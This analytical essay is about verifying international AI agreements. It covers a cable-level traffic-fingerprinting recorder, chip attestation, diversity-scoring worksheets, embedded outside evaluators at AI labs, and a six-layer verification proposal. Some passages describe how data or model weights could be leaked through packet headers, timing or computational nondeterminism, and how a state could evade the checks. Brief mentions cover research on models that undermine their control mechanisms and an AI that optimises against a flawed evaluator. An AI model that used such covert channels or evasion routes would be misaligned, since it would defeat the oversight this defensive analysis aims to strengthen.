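*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. For each group of data packets, the device gives the verifier a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents.

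1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the verifier. The operator keeps the full data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the declared work produces the same output. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

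The verifier can detect widespread false reporting from a small sample. If a fraction p of the records are false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic the data centre handles.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The device needs random numbers for the packet headers, and a side that chose these numbers alone could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

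The device still has weaknesses. Repeating an AI computation rarely gives exactly the same answer, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits for each token, the unit of text that a language model produces. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

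which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls all the output. Better methods for repeating computations exactly could reduce the leak. The team has not yet tested the complete device, and its security also depends on guards and inspectors finding any cable or radio link that bypasses it.

Other recorders would sit inside the data centre and sample traffic between racks, servers or individual chips. They would reveal more about the computation, but they are harder to install and interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may not be possible to tell from traffic within a server whether a model is being trained or used, since both benefit from spreading work across chips. An operator could also divide a large job into smaller ones that look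 harmless.

### The score with three marks

Both monitors are digital, so they count as one technology. If the attestation feature runs on a small processor and the network recorder uses configurable chips, they qualify as different approaches within that technology. NUREG/CR-7007 uses almost the same pairing to illustrate its strategy B.

That single mark brings inherent credit for 12 other criteria, as a mark for different technologies does, and the normalized score reaches 0.83. The user then enters a mark for different quantities sensed through different physical effects, because one monitor examines the chip's internal state and the other examines light in a cable. The user enters a third mark for different purposes, because attestation shows what ran on the chip and the recorder shows what data left through the cable.

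| Attribute | Different approach | Plus different signals | Plus different purpose | One company designed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Logic processing equipment | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Function | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Life-cycle | 48 | 48 | 48 | 20 |
| Signal | 0 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Logic | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Raw score | 226 | 270 | 290 | 252 |
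| Normalized score | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The pair passes with three marks, but only 97 of its 290 points come from differences that the user entered. The worksheet added the other 193 automatically.

Two of the three marks are also open to challenge. Because both monitors ultimately read digital data, a strict auditor might treat their signals as different quantities sensed through the same effect. That would lower the final score only from 1.07 to 1.01. Full signal credit would be much easier to justify for a power meter.

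The mark for a different approach matters more. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a large site might handle some of the recorder's work with software on ordinary processors. An auditor could then decide that the two monitors differ only in architecture. That would lower the score by 33 points to 0.95, and the pair would fail even if the designer could justify every other mark by hand.

### One company behind both monitors

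If an audit finds that the company that designed the AI chip also designed and made the recorder, the pair loses the 10 points it received for having different manufacturers and the 27 points for having different design companies. Its normalized score falls to 0.93, below the threshold.

This is a realistic possibility. According to Baker and colleagues, recording all the traffic between AI chips would require changes to communication hardware that is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. The chip designer may be the company best placed to make those changes. A recorder at the edge of the data centre needs much less of the chip designer's cooperation.

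But the company could get most of the points back. The worksheet gives 7.5 points when one manufacturer makes fundamentally different designs, as a chip and a network device would be. That raises the score to 0.96. If different management teams ran the two projects, the company could claim another 20 points, and the pair would pass again at 1.03.

The NRC report recommends separate teams to compensate for using the same manufacturer. This makes sense for honest mistakes, because separate teams may make different ones. Separation offers much less protection if a government orders the company to weaken both products, or if an attacker steals signing keys that both projects use.

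After the audit removes the credit for different companies, the worksheet also keeps 20 points for different engineers and testers, because those points depend on the original mark for a different approach. If the same engineers and testers worked on both monitors, an auditor would have to cancel these points separately, lowering the score from 0.93 to 0.86.

However, the penalty may be too harsh for Cankaya and colleagues' recorder, because the operator and the verifier each rely on only some of its components and can check those the other relies on. If the chip company made a part that the verifier can observe and check, a flaw in it would do less harm than a flaw in the verifier's own hash processor. An auditor should therefore ask who made the components the verifier relies on, but the worksheet provides no way to distinguish these from the rest.

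### The gap behind the third mark

The mark for a different purpose raised the pair's score from 0.99 to 1.07, which changed the result from a fail to a pass. But the pair received those 20 points because the monitors do partly different jobs.

Control rods and boron achieve the same result in a reactor by different mechanisms, but the recorder at the edge of the data centre can't replace attestation. Cankaya and colleagues explain that the recorder prevents the secret export of results but doesn't directly prevent secret computation. If the chip's security fails, the operator could train a forbidden model, keep it in the building and send out only a few short answers from it, which may give the recorder too little to detect.

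This pair would not meet the first of the NRC's five conditions for diversity within a system, which is that each part can perform every safety function by itself. The verifier might still want both monitors, because together they detect more violations than either alone. But an auditor should give credit for redundancy only on the violations that both can detect. Adding recorders inside the data centre would increase that overlap.

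The pair also has dependencies that the worksheet leaves out:

- **The inventory.** Attestation covers the chips that the verifier knows about, and the recorder covers the known cables. An undeclared rack with its own connection would escape both.
- **Encryption keys.** If traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the recorder, the operator has to store the keys so that the secure facility can read it later. Cankaya and colleagues note that an operator who freely chooses the keys could hide messages in them.
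- **The AI chip itself.** To check the recorder's hashes, the secure facility may repeat the work on the same model of chip.

The last dependency is the most worrying because a hidden flaw in the chip could both produce a false attestation and distort the repeated computation. That flaw would affect both monitors even though the recorder contains no part from the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues suggest also running the operator's code on hardware that the verifier trusts. Another option is to emulate the AI chip in software, but one of the experts they interviewed estimated the overhead at roughly 10,000 times, which limits emulation to very small tests.

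Preckshot's method requires a block diagram, on which an analyst would draw the secure facility as a block and see that it contains the same chip. The worksheet compares only the two monitors, so it does not cover the facility.

### Outside evaluators and the human attribute

Human diversity, which NUREG/CR-7007 calls life-cycle diversity, is the hardest attribute to judge from a design. AI developers have recently begun to test it in practice by bringing outside evaluators into their companies. These evaluators assess safety practices and models rather than treaty compliance, but the question of what a separate organisation adds is the same.

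In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Anthropic wants outsiders to examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. It also expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

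Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

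OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that control them. Their access is limited to an agreed scope, though they may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

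OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot fell short of the promise.

If an auditor treated any two of these organisations as a pair of systems, the pair would score 48 points on the worksheet for having different companies, staff and testers. They would get the same 48 points whether the teams had full access or could see only what the developer selected.

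This omission is serious because all four of OpenAI's assessors depend on OpenAI for their access. If the company's logs leave out a training run, none of the four can find it, because they all rely on those logs. Adding more organisations that read the same logs would not help, just as extra layers hardly helped against the 5% shared cause in the six-layer example.

The organisations also have different assignments. Transluce is reviewing the company's tests, while Apollo Research is looking for one kind of behaviour during training, testing and internal use. This widens the coverage, but a problem that falls within only one assignment has only one outside team looking for it. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect the assessments of both developers.

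Social ties can reduce the difference further. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

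Given these ties, an auditor shouldn't award full credit just because METR and Anthropic are separate legal entities. The ties don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and its willingness to disclose them counts in its favour.

Separate organisations can contribute different incentives. An evaluator without shares in Anthropic lacks the financial reason to play down a problem that an employee with shares may have. An outside team may also bring methods that the developer's staff would not have tried. The right to comment on redactions is valuable too, because readers can learn from the evaluator's comments that something is missing and whether the evaluator objected. None of this replaces a source of information that the developer doesn't control.

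If a network recorder had already given the verifier hashes of the data centre's traffic, evaluators could check the developer's records against them. An altered record would produce a different hash, and a missing one would leave a hash with no matching data. The evaluators and the recorder could then more credibly be called independent of each other than two teams of evaluators who read the same logs.

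### Evidence for each mark

If an auditor starts with the inherent credit switched off, only the 97 points that the user claimed directly count, and the normalized score is 0.36. Each further mark must then be justified before it is added. The table covers all 15 marks that produce the score of 1.07.

| Mark | Points | Evidence | Who could supply it without exposing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different approach; different architecture | 50 | Diagrams of both monitors, checked against real devices | A laboratory that both states accept, which reports only whether they match |
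| Different manufacturer | 10 | Lists of parts, factories and licensed circuit designs | The suppliers, to a neutral firm that reports only the overlaps |
| Different processor, circuit board and data bus | 45 | Scans and dismantling of randomly chosen devices | The same laboratory, with staff from both sides present |
| Different purpose | 20 | A list of violations that each monitor should detect, with the overlap marked | The verification body, from public specifications |
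| Different design company | 27 | Ownership records, development contracts and a list of who can approve updates | Company registries and a financial auditor |
| Different engineers; different testers | 20 | Staff assignments for both projects | A neutral firm that compares the lists and reports the number of shared staff |
| Different signals | 43 | The path from each sensor to its output, and a test in which someone falsifies one input | The operator and the verifier together, using a harmless workload |
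| Different algorithms | 29 | Source code and design documents | Published code for the recorder; supervised inspection for the chip |
| Different timing or order of execution | 22 | Logs of both monitors processing the same event | Testers, using a harmless workload |
| Different operating system; different language | 22 | Lists of software components and build records | The developers, to a neutral firm that reports shared components |

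The pair should probably get no points for timing or order of execution, because it is one of the two criteria that lose their meaning for AI verification. Without those 22 points, the pair scores 0.99. Comparing that score with the average for the surveyed systems somewhat understates the pair's relative standing, because the average would also fall if the criterion were dropped for those systems.

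The recorder is much easier to examine than the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree on a simple, open-source design, inspect its manufacture and dismantle a random sample. If someone had altered 1% of the recorders, dismantling 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same formula used for checking traffic records. This assumes that the laboratory would recognise the alteration.

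Agreeing on one design makes the recorder easier to trust, but every data centre would then have an identical device, so a flaw in the design would affect them all. The pair's score would not change, because it is based on comparing a recorder with a chip, not with another recorder.

The evidence about the AI chip will remain incomplete. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could tamper with a licensed part of the circuit, alter the silicon itself or substitute a different chip inside the package. The laboratory's report would therefore support the marks for different hardware, but it would not prove that the chip has no hidden functions.

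Companies will also be reluctant to hand over source code and supplier lists. Harack and colleagues discuss the conflict between transparency and security, and propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without revealing the inputs. The chip company and the recorder's maker could load their component lists there, and the auditor would receive only the items in common. The facility shouldn't rely on the same chip's attestation to keep the lists secret, because the audit would then depend on the feature it is supposed to examine.

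The documents in the table can establish that the two monitors differ, but the auditor needs a joint test to find out whether one trick defeats both. Early facilities for such tests already exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network recorders with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms on servers with H100 chips. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones.

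An auditor could ask such a team to attack both attestation and a recorder on the same machines, and to note which attacks evaded both. The test would not need the operator's real models or data, so it would expose few secrets. If an attack evaded both monitors, the verifier would have to fix the weakness whether the pair had scored 0.93 or 1.07.

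## Scoring a six-layer proposal for verifying AI agreements

The proposal by Baker and colleagues combines an attestation feature and a network recorder with power sensors and three layers that depend on people. Its claim of independence covers all six layers, so an auditor has to check what any group of them might share.

### Four goals and six layers

The proposal splits each of the verifier's two jobs into two goals:

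- **Accuracy.** Developers really did the work they declared.
- **Compliance.** The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- **No unreported use.** Known data centres do no other large-scale work.
- **No hidden chips.** Nobody has an undeclared data centre, or a large collection of AI chips spread over many sites.

In this scheme, a layer is a set of similar mechanisms that together cover all four goals. A whistleblower programme covers all four by itself, because employees might know about any kind of violation. The sensor layer needs several mechanisms. Power readings could reveal unreported use, and a secure computer could repeat samples of the declared work to check its accuracy and test the declared models for compliance. Inspectors could find hidden chips by tracking chips from the factory until their destruction.

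The layers differ greatly in maturity:

| Layer | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Commercial versions with limited functions | Protection that a determined state could not break |
| Network monitors | Designs and early pilots | A reliable way to show from the traffic that only the declared work ran |
| Power and other physical sensors | Ordinary meters | A reliable way to convert readings into an amount of computation |
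| Whistleblower programmes | Long use in other industries | Evidence of how many people would report a state's violation |
| Staff interviews | Long use in arms control and regulation | Evidence that interviewers can detect coordinated lies |
| National intelligence | Working agencies | A way for other countries to check the findings |

The gaps in the technical layers are large. A monitor that stored all the traffic it captured would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep only samples. Power readings are hard to interpret because an AI chip may use from under 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, depending on the work and how well engineers have optimised it.

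Some of this work has advanced since 2025. The recorder designed by Cankaya and colleagues addresses accuracy and unreported use, and its records could also support a compliance test. It does not detect hidden chips, so it is not yet a full layer. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough to start verifying commercial models. But he warns that its designers did not intend it to withstand a great power, and that it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a state with competent cyber forces.

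### How the researchers arrived at six

Baker and colleagues collected mechanisms from research on AI, arms control and domestic regulation. They looked for ways to defeat each one, revised it, and repeated the process until further progress would have required a separate research project. They also interviewed 18 experts. They then grouped the most promising mechanisms into layers with as little overlap as possible.

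The number six therefore comes from sorting designs by their assumptions. Nobody has attacked the six layers together and counted how many failed. Sorting them this way is a reasonable start and resembles how nuclear analysts judge which blocks are identical, but it is only as good as the researchers' list of possible attacks.

The layers still overlap for some goals. To deal with hidden chips, the chip layer would use chips that refuse to run forbidden work. Baker and colleagues call this approach only partly redundant with the other layers, because the verifier must first find the chip factories, and perhaps older data centres, probably with help from people and satellite images. For compliance, the one mechanism they list outside the AI chip is testing the declared models on separate secure computers. Network monitors and power sensors both seem to depend on this testing.

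This matters because a violator can choose which goal to attack. Suppose again that each layer independently misses 30% of violations. Six layers together miss 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If two of the layers checking a goal rely on the same compliance test, that goal has only five independent checks, which together miss 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a state hides old chips that no technical layer covers, only the three people-based layers remain, and together they miss 0.3³, or 2.7%. That is about 37 times the figure for six layers, so a violator who understood the regime would take that route.

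### What remains when a shared item fails

An auditor can use Preckshot's block method to look for such routes before giving any points. The auditor diagrams what each layer depends on, assumes that one shared item fails in the most harmful credible way, and asks which layers would still detect a violation. The following table is an illustration based on the proposal, and a real audit would need the details of a particular regime.

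| Shared item | Assumed failure | Layers that could still detect a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | The chip signs false records and gives false results when the verifier repeats the work | The three people-based layers; the monitors and sensors only if the verifier can check their records without that chip |
| Declared inventory of chips | A hidden data centre uses older chips that are missing from the inventory | The three people-based layers |
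| Secure analysis facility | The facility approves every record | Chip features that run their own checks; the three people-based layers |
| Compliance-testing software | A forbidden model passes | The three people-based layers, if staff know that the model breaks the rules |
| Inspectors | They miss tampering and fail to act on reports | National intelligence |
| Staff who know of the violation | A small, loyal and closely watched team keeps the secret | The three technical layers; intelligence that does not depend on informants |

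The table includes the inventory because the technical layers cannot examine a chip that nobody has reported, although one of their main purposes is to detect false declarations about how known chips were used. Chips already in circulation are the hardest case because inspectors have no record of where each one has been, though they might trace many of them later.

A state could also use hardware that the inventory was never meant to cover. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the same theoretical computing power as 33 H100 AI chips. They do not assume that anyone could train a frontier model on thousands of consumer devices, but if someone could, all three technical layers would cover the wrong equipment. The people-based layers might still work, because such a network would probably need many accomplices.

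More of the layers rely on inspectors than on anything else they share. Inspectors look for tampering with the chips, monitors and sensors, and the verifier's staff also conduct interviews and meet possible whistleblowers. Expelling inspectors would be obvious, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Corrupt or deceived inspectors are more dangerous because nobody would raise an alarm.

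*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. That is good advice for a regime that has to start soon. But the regime depends more on the same inspectors each time it uses a visit in place of a device.

The people-based layers depend on how many employees know enough to report something. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper named 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper named 529, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper named 1,254. Baker and colleagues think AI could reduce the number of people needed, though managers, builders and maintenance staff might remain. Automation could therefore weaken three layers at once without anyone tampering with them.

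No single failure in the table defeats all six layers, which supports the proposal. But in four of the six rows, the verifier may have only people-based layers left, and their effectiveness is unknown. Two failures together can be much worse. If a hidden data centre uses unlisted chips and has a small, loyal staff, the verifier has little left except satellites, intercepted communications and hacking. These failures would often occur together, because a government that hides a data centre would also choose its staff carefully.

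Layers can also interfere with one another. Confidential computing may encrypt the traffic that a network monitor needs to read. Better computer security protects AI models from theft, but Baker and colleagues note that it could also make cyber intelligence less useful for verification. An auditor who studied each layer separately could miss these conflicts.

### Three pairs on the worksheet

The NUREG/CR-7007 worksheet compares two systems at a time. The trial scores below use its published weights, but the marks are again illustrative.

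The first pair is a chip security feature and a whistleblower programme. They are very different, so the user marks "different technologies". With the automatic credit for 12 other criteria, this scores 243 points, or 0.90.

Much of that credit is meaningless because it is for differences in hardware and software, and a person has neither. The pair gets 45 points for different processors, circuit boards and data buses, and 10 for different equipment manufacturers. It also gets 22 points for differences in the timing of programs, 7 for differences in their language and 15 for differences in their runtime environments, such as operating systems. Without those 99 points, the score falls to 144, or 0.53.

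The user can reasonably add 30 points for a different underlying mechanism and 43 for different signals sensed through different physical effects. With the meaningless credit included, the pair passes at 1.17. Without it, the pair fails at 0.80. (As with the two monitors, dropping those criteria for the surveyed systems too would lower the average.)

The second pair is a network monitor and a power sensor. If the user counts the power sensor as analogue, the same three marks again produce 1.17. But both devices would probably record their readings digitally and send them to computers for analysis. A stricter auditor would say that they differ only in architecture and would ask for evidence of every finer difference:

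| Attribute | Differences to prove | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Architecture | 17 |
| Equipment manufacturer | Makers of fundamentally different designs | 10 |
| Logic processing equipment | Processor, circuit board and data bus | 45 |
| Function | Underlying mechanism | 30 |
| Life-cycle | Company, engineers and testers | 48 |
| Signal | Quantities sensed through different physical effects | 43 |
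| Logic | Algorithms, operating system and language | 51 |
| Total | 13 criteria | 244 |

These 13 marks produce a normalized score of 0.90, the same score that the chip and the whistleblower programme got from one mark. The result also depends on where the auditor draws the boundary. If both devices send their records to the same secure facility, the computers that analyse the records may have the same processors, circuit boards, data buses and operating system. Removing the points for differences in these components lowers the score to 0.68.

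The third pair is a whistleblower programme and staff interviews. Employees choose to report through the programme, but may reveal something by accident in an interview. If the auditor treats the two as different approaches within one technology, the worksheet again adds points for electronics. Adding marks for different purposes and for different information obtained in the same way brings the pair to 275 points, or a score of 1.01. With only those last two marks, the pair scores 0.18.

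| Pair | With automatic credit | With only the marks that make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Chip feature and whistleblower programme | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Network monitor and power sensor | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Whistleblower programme and interviews | 1.01 | 0.18 |

The table's lowest score, for whistleblowing and interviews, is a useful warning because one loyal team could defeat both. The other two scores in that column are in the wrong order. A network monitor paired with a power sensor scores higher than a chip feature paired with a whistleblower programme, even though the monitor and sensor may share a facility, a compliance test and a chip inventory. The worksheet has many lines on which two electronic devices can differ, but few that apply to people.

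### Fifteen pairs and one system

Six layers form 15 pairs, but adding up the pairs' scores doesn't work as a way to score the whole regime, because no score can be negative. A second interview programme identical to the first would add six pairs and almost certainly raise the total.

An average score can rise when a layer is removed. Interviews and whistleblowing would probably score low as a pair, so dropping interviews could raise the average even though the regime would lose a way to catch violations. An average also hides the lowest scores. Nine of the 15 pairs combine a technical layer with a people-based one, and the two layers in each of those pairs would tend to look very different, whatever the technical layers had in common with each other.

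A worked example shows how much the average could conceal. Suppose the three technical layers have a 5% chance of failing together from one cause, and the three people-based layers have a 5% chance of failing together from another. Each layer otherwise misses 30% of violations independently. The chance that one group of three misses a violation is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.3³) = 0.0757

If the two groups are independent of each other, the chance that all six layers miss it is 0.0757², or about 0.57%. That is eight times the figure for six independent layers. If the same government decision sets off both causes, the chance rises to about 5.1%. Each of the 15 pairs would have the same scores in both cases, because the layers' designs do not change.

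Two layers may work separately when they look for unreported use but depend on the same software when they test for compliance, so an auditor would have to compare each pair of layers for each of the four goals. Six layers form 15 pairs, which means up to 60 comparisons. Good results for accuracy would not make up for a gap in the search for hidden chips.

### An opponent who looks for the shared weakness

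The full title of the NRC's guidance limits it to common-cause failures "due to latent design defects", which are unintentional. A state that wants to break an AI agreement can deliberately study the verification system, wait for a convenient moment and recruit an inspector.

An opponent who chooses when to cheat can also make a detection rate misleading. Suppose that a state has 100 opportunities to cheat. The layers would catch any violation in 95 of them, but a shared weakness would let everything through in the other five. If violations happened at random, the verifier would catch 95% of them. But a state that can recognise the weakness will cheat only in those five cases, and the verifier will catch none of its violations.

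The regime still deterred 95 violations in this example, but its record would be hard to interpret. An inspector who found nothing for years could not tell whether the state had complied or had found the weakness. Nuclear plant operators have an easier task, because no one is deliberately hiding defects from their tests.

Buying from different suppliers protects less against an opponent than it might seem. Baker and colleagues report that security researchers have found weaknesses in similar protections from several rival chip makers. A regime could therefore earn full credit for using different manufacturers even if its chips shared a type of weakness that an attacker knew how to look for.

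Research on concealment is also thin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, lists active concealment among the subjects that need more investigation. A single analysis supports the survey's claim that a verifier could detect a facility with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, but does not show how small a facility would have to be to escape detection.

A related problem arises when AI systems write software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) considers an AI system that optimises its work against an evaluator that may share its failures. The AI might not intend to deceive anyone, but the effect would be similar to deception, because the remaining errors are the ones the evaluator cannot detect. Methods for finding accidental defects do not account for this selection of errors.

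### The cost of defeating several layers

Defenders of the six-layer approach can reply that the layers don't need to be perfectly independent. A cheating state has to defeat enough layers to feel safe from detection, and different layers require different skills, equipment and accomplices to defeat. Even if the layers share some weaknesses, their variety could make cheating too slow, expensive or risky.

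Baker and colleagues write that a state might hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do this, and their employees could reveal it. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told them that changing an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and requires several people's approval. Another interviewee estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. The verifier might be able to give most of the leading ones a chance to report an attempt to recruit them.

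A simple calculation shows why extra accomplices matter. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of reporting the violation and decides independently. With 20 accomplices, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

or 18%. If defeating each of the three technical layers takes another 20 people, there are 80 accomplices, and the chance rises to 55%. The technical layers have then made the whistleblower programme three times as effective, even though the state defeated all of them.

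This is the best argument for combining technical and people-based layers, and a comparison of designs would miss it. But it assumes that each accomplice decides independently whether to report. If the security service watches all 80 and holds their families responsible, they will all become less likely to report. The state may also find one weakness that defeats several technical layers. It would then need 20 extra people instead of 60, which would give 40 accomplices and a 33% chance of a report.

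The reply is correct that variety can make cheating harder, but how much harder depends on the easiest route through the layers. A diversity score does not measure how hard that route is. An auditor would do better to ask how many people, how much time and what equipment each attack on a shared item would need.

### A reworked audit

A more useful audit would drop the worksheet's points but keep its list of differences as a source of questions. It would mainly produce tables of shared items like the one above, one for each of the four goals. For every item, the auditor would record which layers should survive its failure and how strong the evidence for that is.

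Words would be better than numbers for grading the evidence, because nobody can add them up:

| Grade | Evidence that a layer would survive the failure |
|---|---|
| Tested | Skilled attackers made the shared item fail, and the layer still detected a staged violation |
| Examined | Outside engineers inspected the installed equipment and found no dependence on the item |
| Corroborated | A source outside the inspected state's control confirmed its documents |
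| Asserted | The only support is the designer's argument or the state's own documents |

Most entries for the six-layer proposal would start as "asserted", because Baker and colleagues themselves say that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. A laboratory's report on an installed monitor could raise an entry to "examined", but only a joint test would raise it to the top rating.

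The "corroborated" grade is based on nuclear inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares what a state reports with what the agency collects through inspections and other safeguards work, and with what it learns from sources such as news reports and other states. A mismatch can reveal a false report. For AI, the auditor might compare a declared chip inventory with factory records and shipping data. If both the records and the data came from companies that the inspected government controlled, their agreement would deserve little credit.

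The auditor should also ask who controls the inspectors. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an engineering standard that distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. An inspector might choose the tests freely and still depend on the inspected party for money. If the same organization pays two inspection teams, the auditor should record that in the table as something they share.

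The next step is to attack the items that several layers share:

| Shared item | Possible test | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | With the operator's agreement, remove some chips from the records before an inspection | Which layers notice, and how soon |
| Secure facility | Arrange for it to approve a set of false records | Whether chip features or staff reports reveal them |
| Compliance test | Submit a harmless model built to pass while breaking a practice rule | Whether tests developed separately catch it |
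| Inspectors | Alter a practice device before a routine visit | Whether they find the change, and who checks their report |

Some tests should combine small violations. A state might do part of a forbidden training run as unreported work in a known data centre and the rest on hidden chips, keeping each part below the verifier's limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limits lower to allow for this, for example at half the size of a forbidden run. Testers could check whether the layers detect work of that size.

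A failed attack is informative only if the attackers are skilled enough. Baker and colleagues found that hardware companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for even the most serious flaws and seldom ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. A state trying to hide a frontier AI project could spend far more. Baker and colleagues propose pilot programmes first, then attacks by world-class teams, perhaps through an international competition or intelligence agencies, and mass production only after that. Intelligence agencies may be the most capable testers, but they also have a reason to keep their best discoveries to themselves, so their failure to report a weakness would be weaker evidence of security than the same result from a team paid to publish.

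For each goal, the final report would give the failure that leaves the fewest working layers, name those layers, and grade the evidence for them. It would not give a single total score. Based on the illustrative table, the entry for hidden chips would show that unlisted chips leave only the people-based layers, for which the evidence is "asserted". The parties could then decide whether to accept the risk, trace more old chips or improve protection for whistleblowers.

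They might also agree on minimum conditions, as the NRC does for diversity within a reactor system. For example, they could require that at least two layers survive any single failure and that attackers have tested both. The proposal would not meet this requirement today, because no team has attacked its layers together and only national intelligence would remain if the inspectors failed. But the parties would know what to work on, which they could not learn from a normalized score of 0.90.

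A detailed audit would also help a party that wanted to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders, and a table of shared weaknesses would be especially useful to them. But keeping the whole audit secret would prevent outside experts from finding mistakes in it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system and keeping others confidential. The parties could do the same with the audit, publishing the shared items and the evidence grades but giving the details of successful attacks only to the people who have to fix the weaknesses.
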